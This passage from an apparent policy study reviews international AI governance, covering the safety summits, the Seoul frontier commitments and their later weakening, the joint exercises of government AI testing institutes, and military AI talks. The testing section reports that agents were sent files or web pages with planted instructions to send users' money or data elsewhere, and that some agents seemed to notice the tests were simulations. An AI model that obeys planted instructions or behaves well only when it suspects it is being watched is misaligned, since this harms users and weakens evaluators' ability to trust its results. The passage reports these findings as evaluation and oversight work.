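Leaving China out makes some of this work possible. Governments will share details of an unpatched flaw in banking software only with countries they trust not to exploit it. Macron wanted rules to keep advanced models away from authoritarian regimes, and allies could hardly have discussed a plan to defend themselves against China with Chinese officials present.

But attackers can use Chinese models, which no G7 government can withdraw. Chinese banks are also part of the system that the ministers want to protect, so an exercise without them cannot test what would happen if a failure spread through Shanghai. The problem of restraint between the two leading AI powers is also unchanged. Lutnick's letter was based on the danger of foreign military intelligence using the models, and the Chinese government would be more likely to see it as a way to keep America's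 lead than as an example to follow.

Unlike the G7's digital track, finance offers a way to involve more countries. China belongs to the G20, so its finance minister also received Bailey's letter. The G20's finance ministers and central bank governors met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September. CADE Project's *G20 supports digital innovation while calling for stronger safeguards* (2026) reports that they backed investment in AI and called for responsible innovation, financial stability and stronger measures against crime that uses new technology. As at APEC, the United States and China could agree that crime was a danger.

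## The AI safety summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

In Asheville the United States and China could agree that crime was a danger. Almost three years earlier, in November 2023, both had signed the declaration of the first safety summit, at Bletchley Park, which dealt with a more central frontier risk, catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The host controls the agenda, so it can take up an uncomfortable subject, and the next host can drop it as easily.

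### Bletchley Park, November 2023

In the declaration published by the UK Government, the participating governments warned that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misused them or if the models acted against their developers' intentions and escaped their control. The governments added that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

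The governments' own promises were less demanding. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write national policies that might differ, and meet again in 2024. No country had to slow a project or accept another country's inspectors, so neither the United States nor China gave the other an advantage by signing.

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the EU, along with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. China is not on the list. Four major developers agreed at the summit to let the new British testing institute examine their systems before release, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Politico reported that three of the four had not given it that access by late April 2024.

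### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with Britain as co-chair. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), leaders representing the same ten countries and the EU that had discussed testing at Bletchley signed the Seoul Declaration. They adopted innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

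China did not sign the leaders' text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, presents this as China holding back. But India, Brazil and most of the other Bletchley signatories did not sign it either, so China's absence is weak evidence that it refused.

Ministers went further than their leaders. In a separate statement, 27 nations promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model becomes too dangerous without extra safeguards. One example was a model that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government expected proposals "over the coming months". This was the closest governments came in the series to a common limit for developers. The next summit's statement, nine months later, contains no such threshold and does not mention the plan to write one.

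### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies made more specific promises than any government: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. By the Paris summit, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA had also joined. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese. Nothing else in the summit series that addressed severe risk and asked for action has included both American and Chinese developers.

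The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents. It has eight numbered commitments, and the central ones build on each other:

- Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
- They set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless something reduces them, and explain how they chose these thresholds.
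- They describe in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold.
- In the extreme case, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

Each company also promised to show how it was doing this by publishing a safety framework before the summit in France, in February 2025.

The last item on the list is a promise of restraint. A company that kept it would hold back regardless of what its competitors did, and in the racing table from the first section might get a 1 while they got 4. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", so it could keep the promise by setting them so high that no model ever reached them. To limit this, the signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. They also agreed that they could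 change their approaches, provided they explained the changes and the reasons in public.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models, shows who delivered.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Safety framework published (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
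| Narrower document published (2) | IBM (a summary of its existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures rather than six, evidently because it includes IBM and Samsung. None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework. The total was still twelve in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks for *Silent Revision* (2026).

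Twelve of the twenty signatories have published frameworks, a fair result for a voluntary promise, but at most nine of those frameworks can be attributed to the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before Seoul, and the commitments drew on them. The deadline seems to have prompted some of the others to publish. More than half of the twelve announced their frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and xAI released a draft on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have not published frameworks. This comparison suggests that the summit had an effect, although companies that sign such pledges are probably more willing to publish anyway.

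*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scores the commitments in the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on every criterion, and a firm "we will" earned more than "we may consider". Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind got 20, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which means that much of the gap is not due to technical difficulty.

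A low score does not mean that a company broke a promise, since it is measured against airline rules that developed over decades of accidents. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly, while one could score well by writing a good framework and not following it. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.

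All twelve companies fell short of their own standard on defining how much risk they would accept, scoring below 25 percent. They had agreed that outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that they don't define measurably. The clause about not deploying has also softened. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting work in the policies it compares, but Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" to steps as large as a pause. Several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released, so one careless release could weaken the standard for all of them.

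xAI shows what can happen when a threshold becomes inconvenient. Its draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of cyber ability exceeded them, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. xAI had only called the document a draft, so it broke no final commitment, but it is hard to see the sequence as a threshold doing its job.

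*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks, and that Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews. The record on other voluntary pledges is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model.

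### Paris, February 2025

France held the third summit, the AI Action Summit, on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The Paris statement covers AI in the public interest, energy use, jobs and avoiding market concentration, but has no passage on severe risk. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there, which fell due the day the statement came out. They promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", such as disinformation.

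Fifty-eight countries signed, including China and India, together with the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom refused, as ThePrint reported. The British government said that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Trump administration, then three weeks old, gave no detailed explanation, but Vice-President J. D. Vance warned in his summit speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The two governments therefore had nearly opposite objections, since Britain, which had started the summit series, wanted more on security and Washington wanted less governance of any kind.

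### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit drew the most signatories. According to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), 91 countries and organisations had endorsed its declaration by 24 February 2026. They included the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia.

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has seven themes, from skills and science to energy efficiency. Under the theme "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures", and they welcome a shared library of technical tools. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "safety" or "risk", and it does not mention the Seoul commitments.

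| Summit | Signatories | US | UK | China | Severe risk in the governments' texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | Shared thresholds promised in the separate text of 27 nations |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | None, apart from a nod to earlier summits |
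| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Britain's signature in New Delhi casts some doubt on its explanation for not signing in Paris, because the Indian text deals with national security even less than the French one did. Britain's wish to stay close to Washington may have mattered more in 2025 than its stated reasons, though nobody has shown this.

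In New Delhi, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. The companies committed to share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effect on jobs and productivity. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* presents this information as evidence for policymakers. The companies also committed to test their models in more languages and cultural settings.

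The five American companies had all signed in Seoul too, so the two sets of promises don't differ because different companies made them. In Seoul they agreed to stop in certain circumstances, while in New Delhi they agreed to things that fit their commercial interests, since a developer that wants customers in India has to know how well its model handles Hindi or Tamil. Keeping the New Delhi promises doesn't put a company at a disadvantage if a competitor ignores them.

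The language tests may still matter for safety, because safeguards that developers have tested mainly in English can fail in other languages, and a criminal can choose which language to write in. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call the commitment the first of its kind and credit it to years of research and advocacy. Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomes the work on usage data as a step towards regular monitoring of AI's effects.

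### Why severe risk dropped out

The summits' names reflect the change, moving from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes New Delhi as a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading the benefits of AI. There are two main explanations for the change, and each accounts for part of it.

One explanation is that hosts and industry preferred an economic agenda. Countries compete for data centres and AI companies, and a summit is a good place to announce new ones. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reported a 200-billion-dollar boost from the event. A host courting chief executives has little reason to ask them, in the same week, under what conditions they would withhold a model. The declaration's praise for industry-led measures fits this explanation well.

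This account fits Paris less well. The French text called for avoiding market concentration and protecting intellectual property, which the largest AI companies had little reason to want. Companies were also a minority in the preparations. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups that met for seven months before the summit.

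The other explanation is that a wider membership had different needs. Like many APEC members, most of the countries that signed in New Delhi have no frontier developer to regulate, and they care more about affordable computing power, trained workers and models that understand their languages. Summits that discussed only catastrophic misuse would have mostly addressed other countries' concerns. Switzerland, the next host, has made the participation of developing countries one of its aims, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

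The growth in membership explains what was added to the texts better than what was dropped. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia all signed the Bletchley declaration, which covers both the development gap and catastrophic harm. At Seoul, leaders almost entirely from rich democracies put innovation and inclusivity beside safety before the membership grew. The texts had room for the new members' subjects alongside severe risk. The drafters chose to drop severe risk, and the change of government in Washington made that choice easier. A host that wanted an American signature in 2026 had good reason to avoid the language of 2023.

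The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities, the opportunities of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The word "safe" has returned, but it now describes the use of AI rather than its development. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is the government's delegate for the summit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates the cost at about six million Swiss francs and states that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes, which addresses the suspicion about industry.

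The summits are also getting further apart. Seoul came six months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow sixteen months after New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, the British government commissioned a "State of the Science" report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to collect what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. The report has kept that subject since. A draft came out at the Seoul summit as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, and the first full edition, renamed the International AI Safety Report, followed in time for the Paris summit. Shorter updates came out in 2025, including one in November on technical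 safeguards and company frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared in February, the month of the New Delhi summit.

The report has continued through three changes of host, while the language on severe risk has disappeared from the summit declarations. Scientists can describe a danger without negotiating what each government will do about it, and no delegation has to accept their wording as policy. But governments can also ignore the report, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it. In Paris the signatories instead supported a new scientific panel under the United Nations, which may in time take over some of the report's role.

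### Frameworks under revision

The Seoul frameworks have continued to change since the deadline. Zhu tracked 710 separate commitments across successive versions from the seven companies that had published more than one. Excluding new commitments, 306 changed in substance, and 230 of those (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. The table shows the revisions from 2026.

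| Company and new version | Weaker, removed or moved | Stronger | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| Meta, 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver, 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Meta and Google DeepMind tightened their frameworks more than they loosened them. Anthropic loosened its framework the most, although Stelling and colleagues had given it the highest score. In its account of version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic explains at length why it relaxed its unilateral commitments, those it would keep whatever its competitors did. This is an example of the restraint problem, since the Seoul commitments gave the company no way to make its competitors hold back too.

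The counts give every commitment equal weight, so losing one item from a list matters as much as losing a promise to pause. One of Anthropic's Claude models assisted with the first round of coding and repeated the coding as a reliability check, and two other Claude models recoded a sample of fifty commitments. No second person coded the changes independently. Zhu also counted changes that both tightened and loosened a commitment as weakenings, though the share is still 70 percent without them.

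The companies had promised in Seoul to be open about changes and the reasons for them. Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of what had changed. For 64 percent of the changes in those eight, readers could not tell from the account which commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30 percent if a general mention of the type of commitment is enough. Readers could not identify 70 percent of the changes that loosened a commitment, compared with 52 percent of those that tightened one. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed a numerical example and a reference period from its threshold for models that speed up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

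### From summit promises to law

No summit body checks the Seoul commitments, and tracking them has fallen mostly to outsiders such as METR and SaferAI. The governments' later declarations did little to help, as Paris noted the commitments and New Delhi left them out. If the commitments depended on the summits, they would do poorly on the tests of repetition and responsibility. They do better on named reporting, because every framework carries its company's name and anyone can compare one version with another. Evidence of sacrifice is harder to find. The studies by Zhu and by Stelling and colleagues examined documents, so they could not show whether any company had delayed a model because of its framework.

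The EU and California now require some AI developers to have safety frameworks. In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must maintain a safety framework, reassess it at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, if they change it materially, to publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

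These laws now do more than the summits to keep the promises in effect. Anthropic's separate compliance framework, from December 2025, repeats the Californian rule on updates almost word for word, and the company moved its commitments on security audits into that framework. The summits still contributed, because the laws build on a type of document that three companies had invented and that the Seoul summit persuaded nine more to write. A legislature can more easily require what much of an industry already does. Getting companies to adopt a common kind of document was a coordination problem, and the summit handled it reasonably well.

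The laws do more to keep the documents in existence than to preserve their content. Zhu found that unidentified changes made up 60 percent of changes in revisions from before 2026 and 67 percent in later ones. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, but they give no sign that the Californian duty has made companies more open. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) puts more pressure on the content, because its signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean matching at least the state of the art. California mostly holds developers to whatever they have written. A company there can raise its own threshold for intolerable risk and still fully meet its duty on revisions by publishing the new text with a justification within thirty days.

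## The network of government AI testing institutes

A law that makes developers publish safety thresholds is of little use unless someone can measure whether a model has crossed them. Several governments have set up AI safety or security institutes to do this. These are public bodies whose engineers and scientists test what advanced models can do, for example whether a model can break into a computer system or help someone make a pathogen. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the American one belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names and are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

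### How the institutes get models

The institutes get unreleased models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. Britain at first relied on promises that four developers made at Bletchley, and most of them were slow to keep those promises. The American institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That November the two institutes published results side by side for the first time, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). They then tested OpenAI's o1 for a limited period and gave the company their findings before the model's release in December, according to NIST. OpenAI could act on the findings but was not required to.

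On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Under the new agreements, the government can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). These versions are useful because an ordinary model may refuse a question about nerve agents, and the refusal hides how much information the model could give a criminal who gets around its safeguards.

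The British institute's access to new models depended on Washington as well as on the companies. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, but it had reversed that request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still treated it as unsettled whether the unpublished American testing framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

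### Ten members and a new name

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link their institutes in an international network. The US Commerce and State departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024. Members issued a mission statement and a joint statement on risk assessment, and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, according to NIST. Donald Trump had won the presidential election two weeks earlier, and *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) described concerns about the American institute's future.

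The institute survived, and in December 2025 it hosted the network in San Diego. Members there renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

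China and India are not members of the network. Members can still test Chinese models that anyone may download, but only after release. They have tested models in Mandarin without a Chinese institute, and in one exercise Australia ran part of the Mandarin testing.

### One model, three scores

The network has published three joint testing exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024 on public benchmarks, including primary-school maths problems and a reading test in which some questions have no answer. They knew the tests were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to find out whether three governments would get the same result. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) shows that their results differed.

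| Team | Maths problems (% correct) | Reading test (score out of 100) | How the team prompted the model on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

In Singapore's first run, the model made nearly three times as many mistakes on the maths problems as it did in the American run. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in the limit on answer length and in the software that picked out the final answer. Once they aligned these settings, the gap almost disappeared.

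The American team got a score more than nine points above the British one on the reading test because it had spent more time working out how to get the best performance from the model. If a government had required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80, the American team would have flagged this model and the other two would have cleared it. A threshold for a dangerous capability therefore means little unless it also specifies how hard testers must try to get the model's best performance.

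### The same questions in ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, in early 2025. It tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili, with prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to override the models' safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, as did people fluent in each language. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the human graders found 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English.

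The automated grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 19 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the grader passed the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked whether a named person's lock of hair could be used for a DNA test. The grader passed the answer because it was factual and cautious, while the human reviewer failed it because it helped the user.

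Translation also created problems. Canada's reviewers, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, found that a prompt meant to test respect for copyright no longer worked because it concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016.

### Agents, and the latest round

The third exercise covers AI agents and is the largest so far. Nine members took part, all except the United States, and the results were published in July 2025 alongside a meeting in Vancouver. The full results are in Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *International Joint Testing Exercise*. In a November 2026 study, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later published exercise.

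Singapore led one half of the testing, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were plainly malicious. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. The better agent behaved safely in 46 percent of cases on average and the other in 23 percent. These rates cannot be compared with those from the second exercise because the models and tasks differed.

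The rates also mix unsafe behaviour with incompetence, because an agent that bungled a harmless task failed too. The agents seemed to resist planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's reviewers concluded that they were worse at carrying the instructions out, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. Some agents seemed to notice that the test was a simulation, which makes their good behaviour less reassuring.

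Britain led the other half, on cyberattacks. Teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two openly available models 119 hacking puzzles, in which the solver has to exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The models solved roughly 60 percent of the easier set and 10 percent of the harder one. The most useful finding concerns repetition. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles in some of its ten attempts but not in others, so a single attempt can easily miss an ability. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of five, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is

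1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

An attacker who can keep trying cares about the 89 percent, not the 20.

Small mistakes in the set-up also distorted results. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues also give two incompatible accounts of how the models responded to "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In their detailed analysis, Model E gets worse as the temperature rises, but in their key findings, Model F does. The detailed figures support the first account, but UK AISI's short summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the second.

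Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in all three testing exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models, while Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to spot the errors had little control over the grading tools. Money alone does not explain the division, since Canada is a rich country. The documents do not show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role.

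### Why the work continued

The network kept meeting while language on severe risk disappeared from the summit declarations. In Seoul in July 2026, it presented its first best-practice guidance, written for independent evaluators. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs, which are largely the problems that the 2024 exercise exposed.

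Agreeing on how to measure AI systems is close to a pure coordination problem. An institute that uses its own method gets results that other institutes can't compare with theirs, and it gains nothing by agreeing on a method and then secretly using another. Taking part doesn't require giving up a model or a market, so a government that dislikes regulation can join as easily as one that favours it.

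The institutes still do some bargaining over whose method becomes the common one, as Fearon would expect. In the 2024 exercise the teams used two testing platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect, and the 2026 guidance builds on a NIST document. In February, NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. But the stakes are low, since an institute whose method isn't chosen only has to learn another institute's software.

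Dropping "safety" from the network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in. Not every member dropped the word at home. Australia announced its own AI Safety Institute two weeks before the network changed its name, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. The network's work changed too. In San Francisco, members had issued a joint statement on risk assessment. By early 2026, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they agreed on clear objectives, reproducible results and quality checks, but not on whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, so an evaluation can meet all the agreed points without testing for anything dangerous.

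### What stays national

None of the three published exercises covered biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and the hacking puzzles came from public benchmarks. The American and British institutes tested unreleased models together, outside the joint exercises, but according to MLex, only the American institute's biology findings appeared in the 2024 results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

According to UK AISI's July 2026 summary, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive test data and successful ways around safeguards. It reasons that publishing them could help criminals and let developers' models learn the answers, which would spoil the test.

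Governments also have a less public-spirited reason to withhold test results. A government that learns how to use a model against a foreign network may want to keep the technique for itself, and each additional government that knows it makes a leak more likely. Coordination therefore stops working when the results become most important. Everyone benefits from a common method for measuring hacking ability, but a list of the attacks that worked is most useful to a government when no other has it.

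Security is only part of the explanation. Developers also have commercial reasons not to share an unreleased model with ten governments, and members may exchange more in private than they publish. But the American request in September 2026 shows that Washington was willing to restrict even a close ally's early access.

### No power over release

The network cannot require a developer to submit a model, delay a release or act on a finding. Its members have differing powers of their own, but they do not exercise them through the network. For example, the allied institutes had no formal part in the American order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026.

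The network has kept up its meetings better than its testing. The meetings have continued through a change of American government and a change of the network's name. The network published its three testing exercises within about eight months, but none followed in the next sixteen. Responsibility is stronger than in most forums, because the members are working institutes with their own staff and Britain has the job of coordinating them in 2026.

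Each exercise has disclosed less about the models tested. The first named the model and gave each team's scores. The second named both models but did not reveal which one did worse, and the third did not name any. Anonymity suits an exercise about methods and may make developers and governments more willing to take part, but it prevents outsiders from using the results to judge any particular model.

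Members have spent money and staff time on the work, but agreeing on a method has not required any of them to give up an advantage. Letting Britain test American models before release comes closer to a concession. The United States temporarily withdrew its consent to this in 2026, and no commitment made through the network prevented it from doing so.

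## Talks on military AI

The institutes' joint exercises test what a criminal or a hostile state could do with a model, but do not cover how armies should use AI. Governments discuss military use mainly in two sets of talks. Ministers endorse voluntary principles at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). An expert group in Geneva has spent years discussing autonomous weapons under an arms treaty. The UN General Assembly also votes on these subjects.

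### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands hosted the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023, South Korea the second in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Like the safety summits, each ended with a non-binding text that governments could endorse. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, compared the support for the three texts.

| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | US | China |
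|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes, by reports at the time |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, 45 later | No | No |

Sources disagree on whether China endorsed the 2023 text. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a reprint of a Reuters report, says China endorsed neither of the two earlier texts, but reports from The Hague at the time listed it among the endorsers.

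Of the 85 countries that went to A Coruña, 35 signed before the summit closed. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 and includes nuclear-armed Britain, France and Pakistan. The share of attending governments that endorsed the summit's text fell from about two thirds at Seoul, where more than 90 governments sent delegations, to about half at A Coruña. Delegates told Reuters (Waldersee, 2026) that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some governments hesitate, so the drop may have had little to do with the principles themselves.

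The A Coruña text has 20 principles. They affirm that people are responsible for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training for operators. Governments should also share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so each decides how much to reveal. According to Spain's Foreign Ministry, the drafters wrote that it was time to put the earlier principles into practice.

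The United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit and published a revised version in November 2023. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. Endorsers promise to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of military AI, to test systems thoroughly, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The revised version dropped the first version's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

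Much of this overlaps with the principles that the United States declined to endorse in A Coruña. The Trump administration may have objected more to the joint text than to the idea of testing weapons, or it may no longer share the Biden administration's goals. The United States, the main sponsor of the American declaration, no longer shows enthusiasm for it.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on these subjects are not binding. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on drafts in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually confirms them in December. The table combines figures from the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*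 (2026).

| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Large military powers against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia, India |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States, Israel |
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Russia, United States, Israel |
| Military AI in general | Assembly, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Russia, United States, Israel |
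| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Russia, United States, Britain, France, Israel |

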